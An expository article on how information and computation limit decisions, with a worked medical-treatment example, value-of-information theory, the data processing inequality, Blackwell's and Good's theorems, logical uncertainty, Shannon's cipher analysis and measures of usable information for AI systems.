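# Computation and Information in AI Decisions: Can Better Inference Make Up for Missing Information?

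## The two reasons a decision can fall short

A decision can fall short of the best available result because the decision-maker lacks relevant information, or has it but draws too little from it. For example, a doctor may never receive a patient's test results, or may receive them and misread them. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, offers a way to measure each problem's effect. The distinction matters for artificial intelligence because AI systems keep getting better at reasoning. Better reasoning directly helps with misread evidence, but it is less obvious how far it can make up for missing evidence.

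### The parts of a decision problem

The standard description of a decision problem comes from *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961). A decision maker chooses among several actions, and the result of each action depends on facts the decision maker is uncertain about. The decision maker assigns a probability to each possible state of those facts. They also assign a payoff to each combination of action and state, which is a number for how good the result would be. The expected payoff of an action is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities, and the aim is to choose the action with the highest expected payoff. Often the decision maker can gather evidence before choosing, which usually takes time, money or other resources.

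A decision maker's information set is everything it has observed or learned from others by the time it chooses. For an AI model, this includes whatever its training stored. Inference is working out from the information set how probable each state is, and then which action does best given those probabilities.

All this assumes a list of actions and a list of possible states. Raiffa and Schlaifer acknowledged that these lists come from outside the formal analysis. In their account, the decision maker first picks a few reasonable contenders by intuition, and only then begins the formal analysis.

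### A patient and a file

A doctor must decide whether to treat a patient for an illness that the patient has with probability 0.3. Treatment has a value of 100 if the patient is ill and −40 if the patient is healthy. Not treating has a value of 0 in both cases.

With no further information, the doctor compares the average outcomes of the two options. Not treating gives 0 and treating gives 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 40 = 2, so treating is slightly better. The two options are equal when the probability of illness p satisfies 100p = 40(1 − p), which gives p ≈ 0.286, just below this patient's 0.3. A set of lecture slides, *Treatment Thresholds & Value of Information*, applies the same calculation to a suspected blood clot in the lung and finds that anticoagulant drugs are worth giving once the probability of a clot passes 3.2%. The threshold is so low because, on the lecture's figures, failing to treat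 a clot does thirty times the harm of treating a patient who has none.

The doctor now receives a long file on the patient, with years of notes, laboratory values and family history. No single page is enough to tell whether the patient is ill. A reader who weighed the whole file correctly would conclude "ill" for 80% of ill patients and "healthy" for 90% of healthy ones.

Of 100 such patients, 30 are ill and 70 are healthy. A perfect reader flags 24 of the ill and 7 of the healthy. Among those 31 flagged patients, the chance of illness is 24/31, or 77%, so the doctor should treat them. Among the other 69, it is 6/69, or about 9%, well under the break-even line, so the doctor should leave them alone. The doctor's total score is 24 × 100 − 7 × 40 = 2,120, or 21.2 per patient. A doctor who knew who was ill would treat only those 30 and score 3,000, or 30 per patient.

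So the example has three benchmarks: 2 for a doctor who ignores the file, 21.2 for one who uses it perfectly, and 30 for one who knows the truth. Let u(a, θ) be the payoff of action a when the facts are θ, let z be the contents of the file, and let E be a probability-weighted average. In the same order, the benchmarks are then max E[u(a, θ)], E[max E[u(a, θ) | z]] and E[max u(a, θ)], where each max is over the actions. The only difference is that the doctor must make the same choice for everybody in the first, can make a different choice for each possible file in the second, and can make a different choice for each true state of health in the third.

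The middle figure, 21.2, is the ceiling of the doctor's information set, the best expected result that any reasoner could reach from it. The information gap is the difference between the result with full knowledge of the facts and this ceiling, here 30 − 21.2 = 8.8. Per hundred patients, the perfect reader loses 600 by leaving 6 ill people untreated and 280 by treating 7 healthy people, an average of 8.8 per patient. Studying the file for longer would not prevent these thirteen mistakes, because the file contains nothing that would set these patients apart.

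The computation gap is the ceiling minus the score the reasoner actually gets. A doctor who ignores the file and treats everyone scores 2, so the computation gap is 19.2. Most real doctors would score between 2 and the ceiling. One who correctly identifies 70% of the ill patients and 80% of the healthy ones scores 0.21 × 100 − 0.14 × 40 = 15.4, which leaves a computation gap of 5.8.

| The doctor | Expected result | Ceiling | Computation gap | Information gap |
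|---|---|---|---|---|
| has no file | 2 | 2 | 0 | 28 |
| has the file and disregards it | 2 | 21.2 | 19.2 | 8.8 |
| reads the file imperfectly | 15.4 | 21.2 | 5.8 | 8.8 |
| uses the file perfectly | 21.2 | 21.2 | 0 | 8.8 |
| knows the truth | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The doctors in the top two rows both score 2, so an observer who saw only their results could not tell them apart. But better reasoning could raise the score of the doctor who has a file by up to 19.2, while it would not raise the other doctor's score at all.

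The computation gap can exceed 19.2 if a reasoner does worse than they would by ignoring the file. A doctor who drew the wrong conclusion from every file, treating the 69 patients who look healthy and sending the rest home, would score −19.2. Milder errors of this kind are common enough that *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) includes them in its account of AI advice, in which people may misinterpret a recommendation, or give it too much or too little weight, and so benefit from it less than they could.

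### What information is worth

The value of information is how much learning something before a decision raises the expected result, before subtracting the cost of learning it. The file raises the best attainable result from 2 to 21.2, so its value is 19.2. The value of perfect information is the value of learning the whole truth, which here is 30 − 2 = 28. Raiffa and Schlaifer formally defined both quantities and showed that the value of perfect information minus the value of the evidence equals the loss a decision maker should still expect after using the evidence well. Here that loss is 28 − 19.2 = 8.8, which is the same as the information gap.

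It is no accident that 19.2 is both the value of the file and the computation gap of a doctor who ignores it. The value of information assumes perfect use. Anyone who uses a piece of evidence less than perfectly collects only part of its value, and the remainder shows up as a computation gap. (The matching measure for further thought, the value of computation, also subtracts what the thinking costs.)

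Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, gave the idea its best-known form in *Information Value Theory* (1966; reprinted in Howard and Matheson's 1984 *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*). He objected that Claude Shannon's theory of communication measures information from probabilities alone, while a decision maker also needs to know what is at stake. By Shannon's measure, news that you have lost everything on the stock market carries the same information as news that there is whale steak for supper, if the two events are equally likely.

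Howard imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an unknown fact for a fee. The most anyone should pay is the expected profit with the clairvoyant's answer minus the expected profit without it. No study of the same fact can be worth more than this, because no study can reveal more than the clairvoyant. Howard applied the idea to a company bidding for a contract. The company's own cost could be anything from 0 to 1 and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2, with all values equally likely. Without further information, the best bid is 1.25, which gives an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost would add only 1/96, while learning the lowest rival bid would add 27/96, doubling the expected profit.

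Knowing the rival's bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost, although the bid is only twice as uncertain, measured by its range. This is because a company that knows the rival's bid can decide whether to win and can bid just below it. Knowing its own cost helps the company avoid unprofitable bids but does not help it predict whether it will win. Learning both facts adds 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values, so the value of information is not always additive.

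The same reasoning explains why much information is worth nothing. Evidence has value only if some possible finding would change the choice. In the patient example, the file is worth 19.2 because it changes the decision from treating everyone to treating only the 31 who look ill. If the initial probability of illness had been 90%, a patient whose file looked healthy would still have had a two-in-three chance of being ill. The doctor would have treated everyone regardless, and the file would have been worth 0. With these payoffs, the file has value only when the initial probability is between about 5% and 64%.

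Value in this sense is also an average, and good information can do harm in single cases. In every hundred patients, the file lets the doctor avoid treating 63 healthy ones, which saves 2,520, but it also leads the doctor to withhold treatment from 6 ill ones who would otherwise have had it, which loses 600. The difference, 1,920, is the 19.2 per patient. In a 1967 follow-up paper, Howard calculated that the bidding company in his example would have a 7 in 32 chance of ending up worse off if it learned its own cost than if it didn't. So one bad outcome is poor evidence that the decision maker lacked information or reasoned badly.

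The value of a piece of evidence also depends on what the decision maker already has. Suppose the doctor can order another test that is exactly as accurate as the file, with errors that are independent of the file's given the patient's true condition. That test would be worth 19.2 on its own. For a doctor who already uses the file perfectly, it raises the ceiling from 21.2 to about 23.5, so it adds only about 2.3.

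Recent research on how people work with charts and AI systems uses the same quantities under other names. In the terms of *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023), the 2 in the patient example is the rational baseline and the 21.2 is the rational benchmark. The paper uses the difference between them as a yardstick for people reading a chart. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) applies the benchmark to explanations of AI output, as an upper bound on how well anyone with only the same evidence could do. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) considers how much a person would gain from ideal use of some further information, compared with ideal use of only the information their decisions already reflect.

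This last comparison is the useful one for AI advice. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) treats an AI system's prediction as further evidence, alongside the features of the case and the human's own first judgment. Suppose an AI system reads the patient's file and gives the doctor a verdict, and that it has no medical knowledge the doctor lacks. The verdict is worth nothing to a doctor who already uses the file perfectly, but it can be worth the full 19.2 to one who made no use of the file. Because the AI supplies no new facts about the patient, the whole gain comes from closing a computation gap.

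### Where more capable AI comes in

Whether better inference can make up for missing information depends on two questions. The first is whether greater capability closes only the computation gap or can also narrow the information gap. The second is whether real systems are anywhere near eliminating the computation gap.

The question about the two gaps is difficult partly because people use "capability" loosely. They may call a system more capable because it has more knowledge stored from training, reasons better, or can do more in the world, such as run a search or order a test. These three kinds of capability affect the gaps differently.

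Stored knowledge belongs to the information set, so more of it can raise the ceiling. Suppose the six ill patients whom the perfect reader missed all share an odd pattern of laboratory values that a specialist would recognise as an early sign of the disease. A system that had learned the pattern in training could pick out those six from the same file. If it flagged no additional healthy patients, its ceiling would be 27.2 and its information gap only 2.8. The improvement would come from a fact about the disease that the other reader did not have, though it might look like cleverer reading to an onlooker.

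With knowledge and evidence held fixed, better reasoning moves the result towards 21.2 but not beyond it. The ability to act raises that limit by bringing in new evidence, as the further test did, though obtaining the evidence has a cost. Deciding which test is worth ordering also takes reasoning, so better reasoning may lead to more information if the system is free to investigate rather than having to answer from a fixed file.

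If an AI system already scores 21 on the patient's file, perfect reasoning would add only 0.2 points, so any large improvement has to come from new evidence. If it scores 5, perfect reasoning would add 16.2 points without any new evidence. The ceiling is easy to calculate in this example because the probabilities are stipulated. Outside such examples, the true probabilities aren't given, so researchers have to estimate how far a system is from its ceiling.

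## Why reasoning cannot exceed the ceiling set by the evidence

No reader of the patient's file can average more than 21.2, however long or cleverly they think. The evidence sets a similar ceiling for any decision, because reasoning can process the evidence but cannot add new observations. Information theory measures this limit in bits, and decision theory in payoffs.

### Processing evidence adds no information

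Shannon's theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. H(X) is the uncertainty about some fact X, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing evidence Y. The mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is the average amount by which seeing Y reduces uncertainty about X. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) illustrates this with a playing card of unknown suit. Learning the card's colour narrows four equally likely suits to two, which cuts the uncertainty from two bits to one, while learning its face value leaves the uncertainty at two bits.

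In the patient example, X is whether the patient is ill and Y is the conclusion the whole file supports. The uncertainty about X starts at about 0.88 bits, and knowing Y reduces it by about 0.35 bits.

Now suppose someone derives Z from Y without examining the patient again. Z might be a summary, a risk score, or the chain of reasoning that a language model writes before it answers. Z then depends on X only through Y, which is written X → Y → Z. The data processing inequality is the theorem that I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y) in every such case. Anything a reasoner derives from the evidence alone therefore contains no more information about the world than the evidence does.

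The proof adds up what Y and Z jointly reveal about X in two different orders:

I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

The left side is the information Y gives about X plus whatever Z adds to it, and the right side is the information Z gives about X plus whatever Y adds. Z adds nothing once Y is known, so the second term on the left is zero. The second term on the right cannot be negative, because evidence never increases uncertainty on average. So I(X;Y) is at least as large as I(X;Z).

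Some processing loses no information. Xie's *Lecture 4* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias, where the number of heads reveals as much about the bias as the full sequence of tosses. It also covers Fano's inequality, which uses the number of missing bits to set a lower limit on the error rate. If there are 1,024 equally likely answers (10 bits of uncertainty) and the evidence supplies only 4 bits, anyone choosing an answer will be wrong at least half the time.

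Adding randomness to the reasoning doesn't help either. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) proves a version of the inequality that applies to individual objects and measures information by the length of computer programs. A deterministic algorithm can increase the information one object holds about another by at most a constant, and a randomised algorithm has only a negligible probability of exceeding that limit.

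Y has to stand for all the available information, including background knowledge such as the specialist's, so the specialist's higher ceiling does not violate the inequality.

### From bits to decisions

As Howard objected, bits do not measure what a decision maker stands to gain. The statistician David Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) compares sources of evidence by their usefulness for decisions. One source is a garbling of another if someone could produce its output by adding random noise to the other's output, without knowing the truth. Blackwell's theorem is that one source is at least as useful as another for every decision, whatever the payoffs and initial probabilities, exactly when the second is a garbling of the first.

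In 1951 Blackwell proved that a garbled source is never more useful than the original, but he could prove the converse only for two hypotheses. Sherman and Stein extended the converse to any evidence with a finite number of outcomes. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), Blackwell gave a new proof that removed this restriction.

The easy direction, as QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains, is that anyone with the better source can generate the weaker one by adding randomness, then copy whatever the holder of the weaker source would do. For the other direction, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) uses a geometric argument. It considers the set of all behaviours that the first source allows, each described by how often the decision maker takes each action in each state. If the second source is not a garbling of the first, it allows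 some behaviour outside this set, and a plane separates that behaviour from the set. The plane's coefficients form a table of payoffs under which the decision maker does better with the second source.

Suppose an assistant replaces the patient's file with a one-word summary, and in a random 10% of cases writes the opposite of what the file supports. The summary is "ill" for 74% of ill patients (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and for 18% of healthy ones. Per hundred patients, a doctor who follows it treats 22.2 ill people and 12.6 healthy ones, and scores 2,220 − 504 = 1,716. This lowers the ceiling from 21.2 to about 17.2 points per patient, and the mutual information from 0.35 bits to 0.21. The doctor cannot recover the missing 4 points by reasoning, because nothing in the summaries shows which ones the assistant reversed.

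An imperfect reader has the same effect as noise. The doctor who correctly identified 70% of ill patients and 80% of healthy ones has the same error rates as a perfect reader who randomly changes 16% of "ill" findings and 13% of "healthy" ones. The loss of 5.8 is a computation gap for that doctor, but part of the information gap for a colleague who hears only the doctor's verdict.

*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Blackwell's order as only partial, so it leaves many pairs of sources unranked. With the original payoffs, a blood test that detects every ill patient but also flags half of the healthy ones would have a ceiling of 16, well below the file's 21.2. But if treating an ill patient were worth 1,000 instead of 100, the blood test's ceiling would be 286 and the file's would be 272, because the doctor would treat everyone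 regardless of what the file showed. Which source is better depends on the payoffs, because neither is a garbling of the other.

### Why free evidence cannot hurt an ideal reasoner

Reasoning cannot raise the ceiling set by the evidence. The statistician I. J. Good proved in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967) that free evidence cannot lower it. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, reports an earlier version of Good's result in an unpublished manuscript that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another forerunner in a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931.

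Let e₁, e₂ and so on be the possible findings, and let EU(a|eₖ) be the expected payoff of action a after finding eₖ. A decision maker who acts at once can expect

maxₐ Σₖ Pr(eₖ) EU(a|eₖ)

and one who looks first can expect

Σₖ Pr(eₖ) maxₐ EU(a|eₖ).

The first expression is the maximum of an average, and the second is the average of the maxima. The second is never smaller, because a decision maker who looks first can still take the same action whatever they find, and so do as well as one who acts at once. The second is larger whenever some possible finding would make a different action strictly better.

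### What happens when the assumptions fail

These results describe an ideal reasoner with unlimited computation, a correct model of how the evidence relates to the facts, and a complete list of possibilities. The reasoner is also the only decision maker, and looking at the evidence changes only its beliefs.

Unlimited computation is the least realistic of these assumptions. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In Shannon's terms, the messages contain as much information about the opponent's plans as the plain text, because a reader with unlimited computation could decrypt them. But they are nearly useless to a reader who can't break the code. Xu and colleagues therefore define usable information as the part that a reasoner with limited computing power can extract.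 Decryption increases it, which they describe as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) argues that there is no violation, because processing only makes existing information easier to use. Both descriptions are defensible, because computation can increase usable information but not Shannon information.

Extra evidence can also harm a limited reasoner. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that usable information can be negative in a single case, meaning that the model would have predicted better by ignoring its input. Usable information cannot be negative on average, but only because Xu and colleagues assume that the reasoner can ignore the input and uses the best method available to it.

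Real reasoners often fall short of this. Suppose only 2% of patients have the disease, and a doctor forgets how rare it is and treats everyone whose file points to illness. Of 1,000 patients, the doctor treats 16 ill people and 98 healthy ones, for a total score of 1,600 − 3,920 = −2,320, or about −2.3 per patient. Without the files, the doctor would have treated nobody and scored 0. Other mistakes in updating can also make information harmful. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) cites a theorem by Whitmeyer about a class of updating rules closely related to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities. Under every rule in the class except Bayes' rule itself, a more informative source lowers the expected payoff in at least one decision.

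Good's theorem also requires exact probabilities. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that the theorem does not extend to reasoners with imprecise beliefs, such as someone who thinks only that the chance of illness is between 20% and 40%.

A wrong model can do similar damage even when the arithmetic is perfect. If the file had become no better than a coin toss and the doctor still trusted it, the doctor would treat half of the ill patients and half of the healthy ones. The average result would be 1, compared with 2 from treating everyone. The doctor would still expect 21.2, because the value of evidence in Good's theorem is calculated from the reasoner's own probabilities. Those probabilities cover only the possibilities the reasoner has considered, so the theorem offers no protection against a disease the doctor has never thought of.

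Even free information can leave someone worse off if other people react to their having it. In one version of the "market for lemons" described by the economist George Akerlof, a good car is worth $10,000 to its owner and $12,000 to a buyer, a bad one is worth nothing to its owner and $2,000 to a buyer, and the two kinds are equally common. If neither side can tell which kind a car is, they can trade at $6,000 and each expect to gain $1,000. Now suppose the owner learns the car's quality, and the buyer knows this. The owner of a good car will not accept less than $10,000, but a buyer would not pay that much for a car worth $7,000 on average. Only bad cars sell, for perhaps $1,000, and the owner's expected gain falls to $500.

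Another person's prediction can have the same effect. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, imagines a psychologist who puts $1 in whichever of two boxes she expects you to pick without evidence. Someone then offers you a note naming the box with the money, and you think the note is 90% likely to be right. If you trust the psychologist's prediction, you can expect $1 without reading the note but only $0.90 after reading it, because you will then follow the note.

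Getting information can itself change the outcome, even when nobody else is involved. Schwarz gives the example of a crime novel, which is less enjoyable once the reader knows who the villain is. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and tests it by lighting it.

### Working out what information would be worth

Good's theorem guarantees that free evidence never has negative value for an ideal reasoner, but when evidence isn't free, the reasoner also needs to know how much it is worth. This is a short calculation for the doctor's single decision. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues, October 2026) studies problems with several stages, in which chance events alternate with the agent's actions, and represents each problem as a tree. The agent can't tell some of its decision points apart, so it must follow the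 same plan at all of them. New information lets it distinguish some of these points.

Howard calculated the value of information for known payoffs. Berker and colleagues instead measure the largest factor by which the information could multiply the agent's best expected result, over all possible non-negative payoffs. This suits cases such as a privacy rule, which may take effect before anyone knows what decisions people will use the data for. If the factor is small, the information can't help much for any of these payoffs.

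They show that finding this factor amounts to colouring a graph. For any plan the informed agent could follow, the graph contains every end point of the tree that the plan might reach. A line joins two end points if no uninformed plan could reach both, because the agent would have to act differently at points that look the same to it. Joined end points must have different colours. A single uninformed plan can reach all the end points of one colour, so the number of colours needed is the number of uninformed plans needed to cover what the informed plan reaches. The value of the information is the largest such number over all informed plans, when an end point may be divided between several colours.

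In the simplest example, a buyer doesn't know whether a car is good or a lemon. An inspection lets the buyer purchase the good car and decline the lemon. Without it, no single plan does both, so the graph needs two colours and the value is 2. The doctor's problem has the same structure, so knowing the truth can at most double the result when no payoff is negative. Adding 40 to every payoff in the original example leaves none negative. The result is then 42 without information and 70 with the whole truth, a ratio of about 1.7.

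For an agent that forgets nothing, the value of perfect information equals the size of the largest group of end points in which every pair conflicts, so it is always a whole number. This group is easy to find for any one informed plan, but the number of plans can grow exponentially with the number of decision points. Berker and colleagues proved that deciding whether the value reaches a given threshold is NP-complete. This means that a proposed solution is quick to check, but a method that is fast in every case would also solve a large family of other problems for which no fast method is known.

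Their proof uses one such problem, maximum coverage, which is like choosing sites for k clinics so that they serve as many villages as possible. They turn it into a decision tree in which chance first picks a village, and the agent chooses one of k slots without seeing it. Chance then picks a site that could serve the village. The agent has to name the village after seeing only the slot and the site.

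End points from different slots always conflict, while two from the same slot conflict only if they share a site. The largest conflicting group therefore uses one site for each slot, and its size is the number of villages that those k sites serve. So anyone who could quickly compute the value of perfect information could also quickly find the best possible coverage. (GPT-5.5 Pro found this construction after the researchers had tried similar ones.)

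Even an approximate answer can be hard to compute. Unless every NP problem has a fast solution, no fast method can guarantee an estimate of more than about 63% of the true value in all cases. The calculation becomes manageable when only a few points look alike to the agent at a time. Under standard assumptions about computational complexity, it is even harder to calculate what an agent would gain from remembering things it has forgotten.

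These are worst-case results for payoffs that are not yet fixed. An agent that forgets nothing can calculate what the information would add by working backwards from the end points, provided the payoffs are known and the tree is small enough to write out in full. But an agent that has to decide what to learn before it knows what the knowledge will be for may be unable to calculate the value of that knowledge, even with a perfect model of the problem.

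## What computation adds when no new evidence arrives

A person can have all the information needed to answer a question and still not know the answer. Anyone who knows the definition of π could in principle find its 87,653rd digit, but would have to calculate for a while to learn whether it is a 7. The calculation adds no observations, so it doesn't raise the ceiling that the available information sets on accuracy. It can still bring the reasoner closer to that ceiling, sometimes turning a guess into certainty.

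### Uncertainty that thought can remove

You can know a computer's program and still not know what it will output. The input may depend on a coin toss you didn't see, and no amount of thinking will tell you how the coin landed. Or you may know the input but not have worked out what the program does with it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) calls the first kind of uncertainty empirical and the second logical.

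The difference matters for decisions even when the probabilities are the same. Suppose a bet costs $2 and pays $10 if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit should give this a probability of 10% and decline, because the bet loses $1 on average. Calculating the digit first would reveal a profitable bet one time in ten, with a gain of $8, so the calculation is worth 80 cents minus whatever it costs. This person is compute-limited. If the bet were instead on a digit that a machine had drawn at random and hidden, the probability would still be 10%, but the person would be information-limited and no calculation would be worth anything.

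Standard probability theory does not allow a 10% probability for a claim about a digit of π. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, this follows from arithmetic, so any true statement of arithmetic, such as 1 + 1 = 2, implies it. A reasoner who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must then be certain of the digit too. The same argument applies to every theorem, so a perfectly consistent reasoner knows all the logical consequences of what it believes. Philosophers call this logical omniscience, and the ideal reasoner who defines the ceiling has it.

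I. J. Good, who proved that free evidence cannot hurt such a reasoner, pointed out this problem in 1950 and proposed a weaker standard of consistency for limited reasoners. He later used the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that changes through thought alone. In one of his examples, a chess player who analyses a position revises the estimated chance of winning, although nothing on the board has changed.

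Garrabrant and colleagues propose a way to assign probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them, using an imaginary stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the statement on a given day is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover keeps adding to a list of proved statements. The reasoner meets their standard, the logical induction criterion, if no trader with a quickly computable strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking only limited losses.

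Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that, under this requirement, every probability must eventually settle on a single value. If the price of a share swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying at 40 and selling at 60. Similarly, if the reasoner kept charging 30 cents for claims of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7", a trader who sold those shares would gain about 20 cents on each, on average. The price must therefore approach 10 cents, unless some fast method can predict the digits, in which case traders would use it and the prices would have to reflect it. So the reasoner learns patterns in mathematics long before the theorem prover reaches the individual cases.

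Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet this criterion. They acknowledged that it uses computing power inefficiently, doesn't choose what to think about, and has guarantees that hold only in the long run. Their result shows that there can be principled rules for changing one's mind without new evidence, but it doesn't provide a way to estimate how much a practical system would gain from another hour of computation.

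### When the evidence fixes the answer

Codebreaking shows where computation stops helping, because the evidence is easy to count. In 1949, Shannon asked in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* how much of a coded message an enemy with unlimited time would need in order to read it.

A simple cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, according to a fixed random table. The enemy knows the method and that the message is in English, but does not have the table. There are 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, possible tables, so the enemy starts with about 88 bits of uncertainty about which one was used.

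The enemy can make progress because English is predictable. A random letter would carry 4.7 bits, but English text carries only about 1.5 bits per letter, partly because a *u* nearly always follows a *q* and some words are far more common than others. The remaining 3.2 bits per letter are redundancy. Most tables would turn the coded message into gibberish, so the enemy can rule them out, and each letter of coded text removes about 3.2 bits of uncertainty about which table is right. The enemy starts with about 88 bits of uncertainty, so after about 88/3.2 ≈ 28 letters, only one table is likely to produce sensible English. Shannon called this length the unicity distance.

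Shannon's own estimate of the redundancy was lower, at about 2.3 bits per letter. But he also took into account that a short message doesn't contain every letter of the alphabet, so the enemy needn't recover the whole table. This gave a unicity distance of about 27 letters, which matched practical experience. With 30 letters there was nearly always just one solution, while with 20 it was usually easy to find several.

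Shannon worked through the narrowing for a much simpler cipher, which shifts every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. There are only 26 possible keys. The message in his example began in the middle of the word "increases", with the letters *creas*. (The table converts his measure of uncertainty to bits.)

| Letters intercepted | Probability of the true reading | Remaining uncertainty (bits) |
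|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

After four letters, only two readings are left, and the wrong one has a probability of 0.63. A perfect reasoner would bet on the wrong reading at that point, because it is more likely. The reasoner needs the fifth letter to identify the correct one.

The random table requires more letters. Shannon estimated that eight letters of coded text would fit about an eighth of all reasonable English sequences of that length, and that 15 letters would still leave many possible readings. An enemy with unlimited time could list these readings and work out how likely each one is, but could not tell which one was correct.

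Ingenuity can even mislead an analyst who has too little text. Shannon mentioned enthusiasts who claimed to find ciphers in Shakespeare's works as evidence that Francis Bacon wrote them. He warned that an analyst with short or doubtful material and a complicated enough method may read a solution into the text. He advised trusting a solution only if the text was considerably longer than the unicity distance.

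When an enemy has enough text to determine a cipher's unique solution but hasn't found it, the whole shortfall is a computation gap. Shannon noted that two ciphers with equally many keys may need the same amount of text for a unique solution but very different amounts of work to find it.

Some ciphers never reach this stage. In a one-time pad, the sender shifts each letter of the message by a separate random amount. The list of shifts is the key, and the sender never uses it again. For any message of the right length, exactly one key would have produced the coded text, and all keys are equally likely. Shannon's smallest example has only two messages, "yes" and "no". A coin toss decides whether 0 stands for "yes" and 1 for "no", or the reverse. An enemy who thought "yes" was 70% likely before intercepting a 0 should still think so afterwards. Without the key, the coded message contains no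 information about the answer, so no amount of computation can extract any.

### Measuring what a limited reader can use

Xu and colleagues give a formula for the usable information that a limited reader can extract. They call it predictive V-information, where V is the set of prediction methods available to the reader:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

H_V(Y|X) = inf E[−log₂ f[x](y)], over all methods f in V

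Here X is the evidence, Y is what the reader wants to predict, and f[x](y) is the probability that method f assigns to the true answer y given x. The penalty for uncertainty, −log₂ f[x](y), is 0 bits if that probability is 100%, 1 bit if it is 50%, and 2 bits if it is 25%. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average penalty that the methods available to the reader, V, can reach or approach, and H_V(Y) is the lowest when the reader doesn't see X. The difference between the two is how much the evidence helps this reader. If V includes every possible method, the difference equals Shannon's mutual information.

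Suppose an intercepted message, encrypted with the public-key cipher RSA, is equally likely to order an attack or a retreat. The public key and the coded text together determine the message, so a reader with unlimited computation could learn the order, and the mutual information is 1 bit. A reader who understands plain language but can't break RSA can do no better than 50–50. That reader's average penalty is 1 bit with or without the message, so the V-information is 1 − 1 = 0. If someone decrypts the message, the penalty falls to 0 and the V-information rises to 1 bit.

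The data processing inequality still holds, because the mutual information is 1 bit both before and after decryption. With a one-time pad, the V-information is zero for every V that lacks the key.

Unlike mutual information, V-information can depend on the direction of the inference. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but finding the primes from their product is hard. The primes therefore give a computationally limited reader far more usable information about the product than the product gives about the primes.

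Different readers can also get different amounts of information from the same text. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* measured this in more than six million Etsy product listings. Listings written after ChatGPT's release contained 0.143 bits more information that a language model could use to predict whether an AI agent would select the product, over 40% of the largest possible increase. A study with human readers found little or no change in the information that people could use.

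### Structure and apparent randomness

V-information measures how much a piece of evidence helps with a particular prediction, but not how much a system learns that it could reuse elsewhere. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of this reusable learning.

They consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T. A program is useful if it is short and also predicts the data well, so that few additional bits are needed to describe the data. The best program P* has the smallest total:

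P* = argmin { |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)] }

The length of this best program, |P*|, is the epiplexity of the data. It measures how much structure a learner with that much time can find. The second term, E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how much still looks random to that learner. A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either. A series of fair coin tosses has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because the only thing to learn about it is that it is random.

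Pseudorandom number generators show how much these quantities can depend on the observer's computing power. Such a generator turns a short random seed into a long sequence that no fast algorithm can tell apart from coin tosses. If a 256-bit seed produces a million bits, an observer with unlimited time has only 256 bits of uncertainty, because the seed determines the whole sequence. To an observer limited to fast algorithms, nearly all of the million bits look random. Finzi and colleagues proved that a deterministic calculation can create this apparent randomness, provided such generators exist, as cryptographers believe. But the calculation creates almost no epiplexity, so the limited observer has almost nothing to learn from the sequence.

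Searching through all possible programs is impractical, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simpler method, prequential coding, measures the network's error on each new example before training on it, then adds up the amounts by which these errors exceed the final error. The total is small if the network learns everything at once or learns nothing, and large if it keeps improving for a long time. Because the method subtracts one upper estimate from another, the result is not a guaranteed bound.

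Requential coding is more rigorous. A "student" network trains on artificial examples generated by a "teacher" network, and the method adds up the differences between their predictions at each step. The sum is roughly the number of bits needed to recreate the student by repeating its training. Requential coding takes 2 to 10 times as long as the simpler method and typically gives estimates several times smaller. The two methods mostly agree on which datasets have more epiplexity, so comparisons between datasets are more reliable than the absolute numbers.

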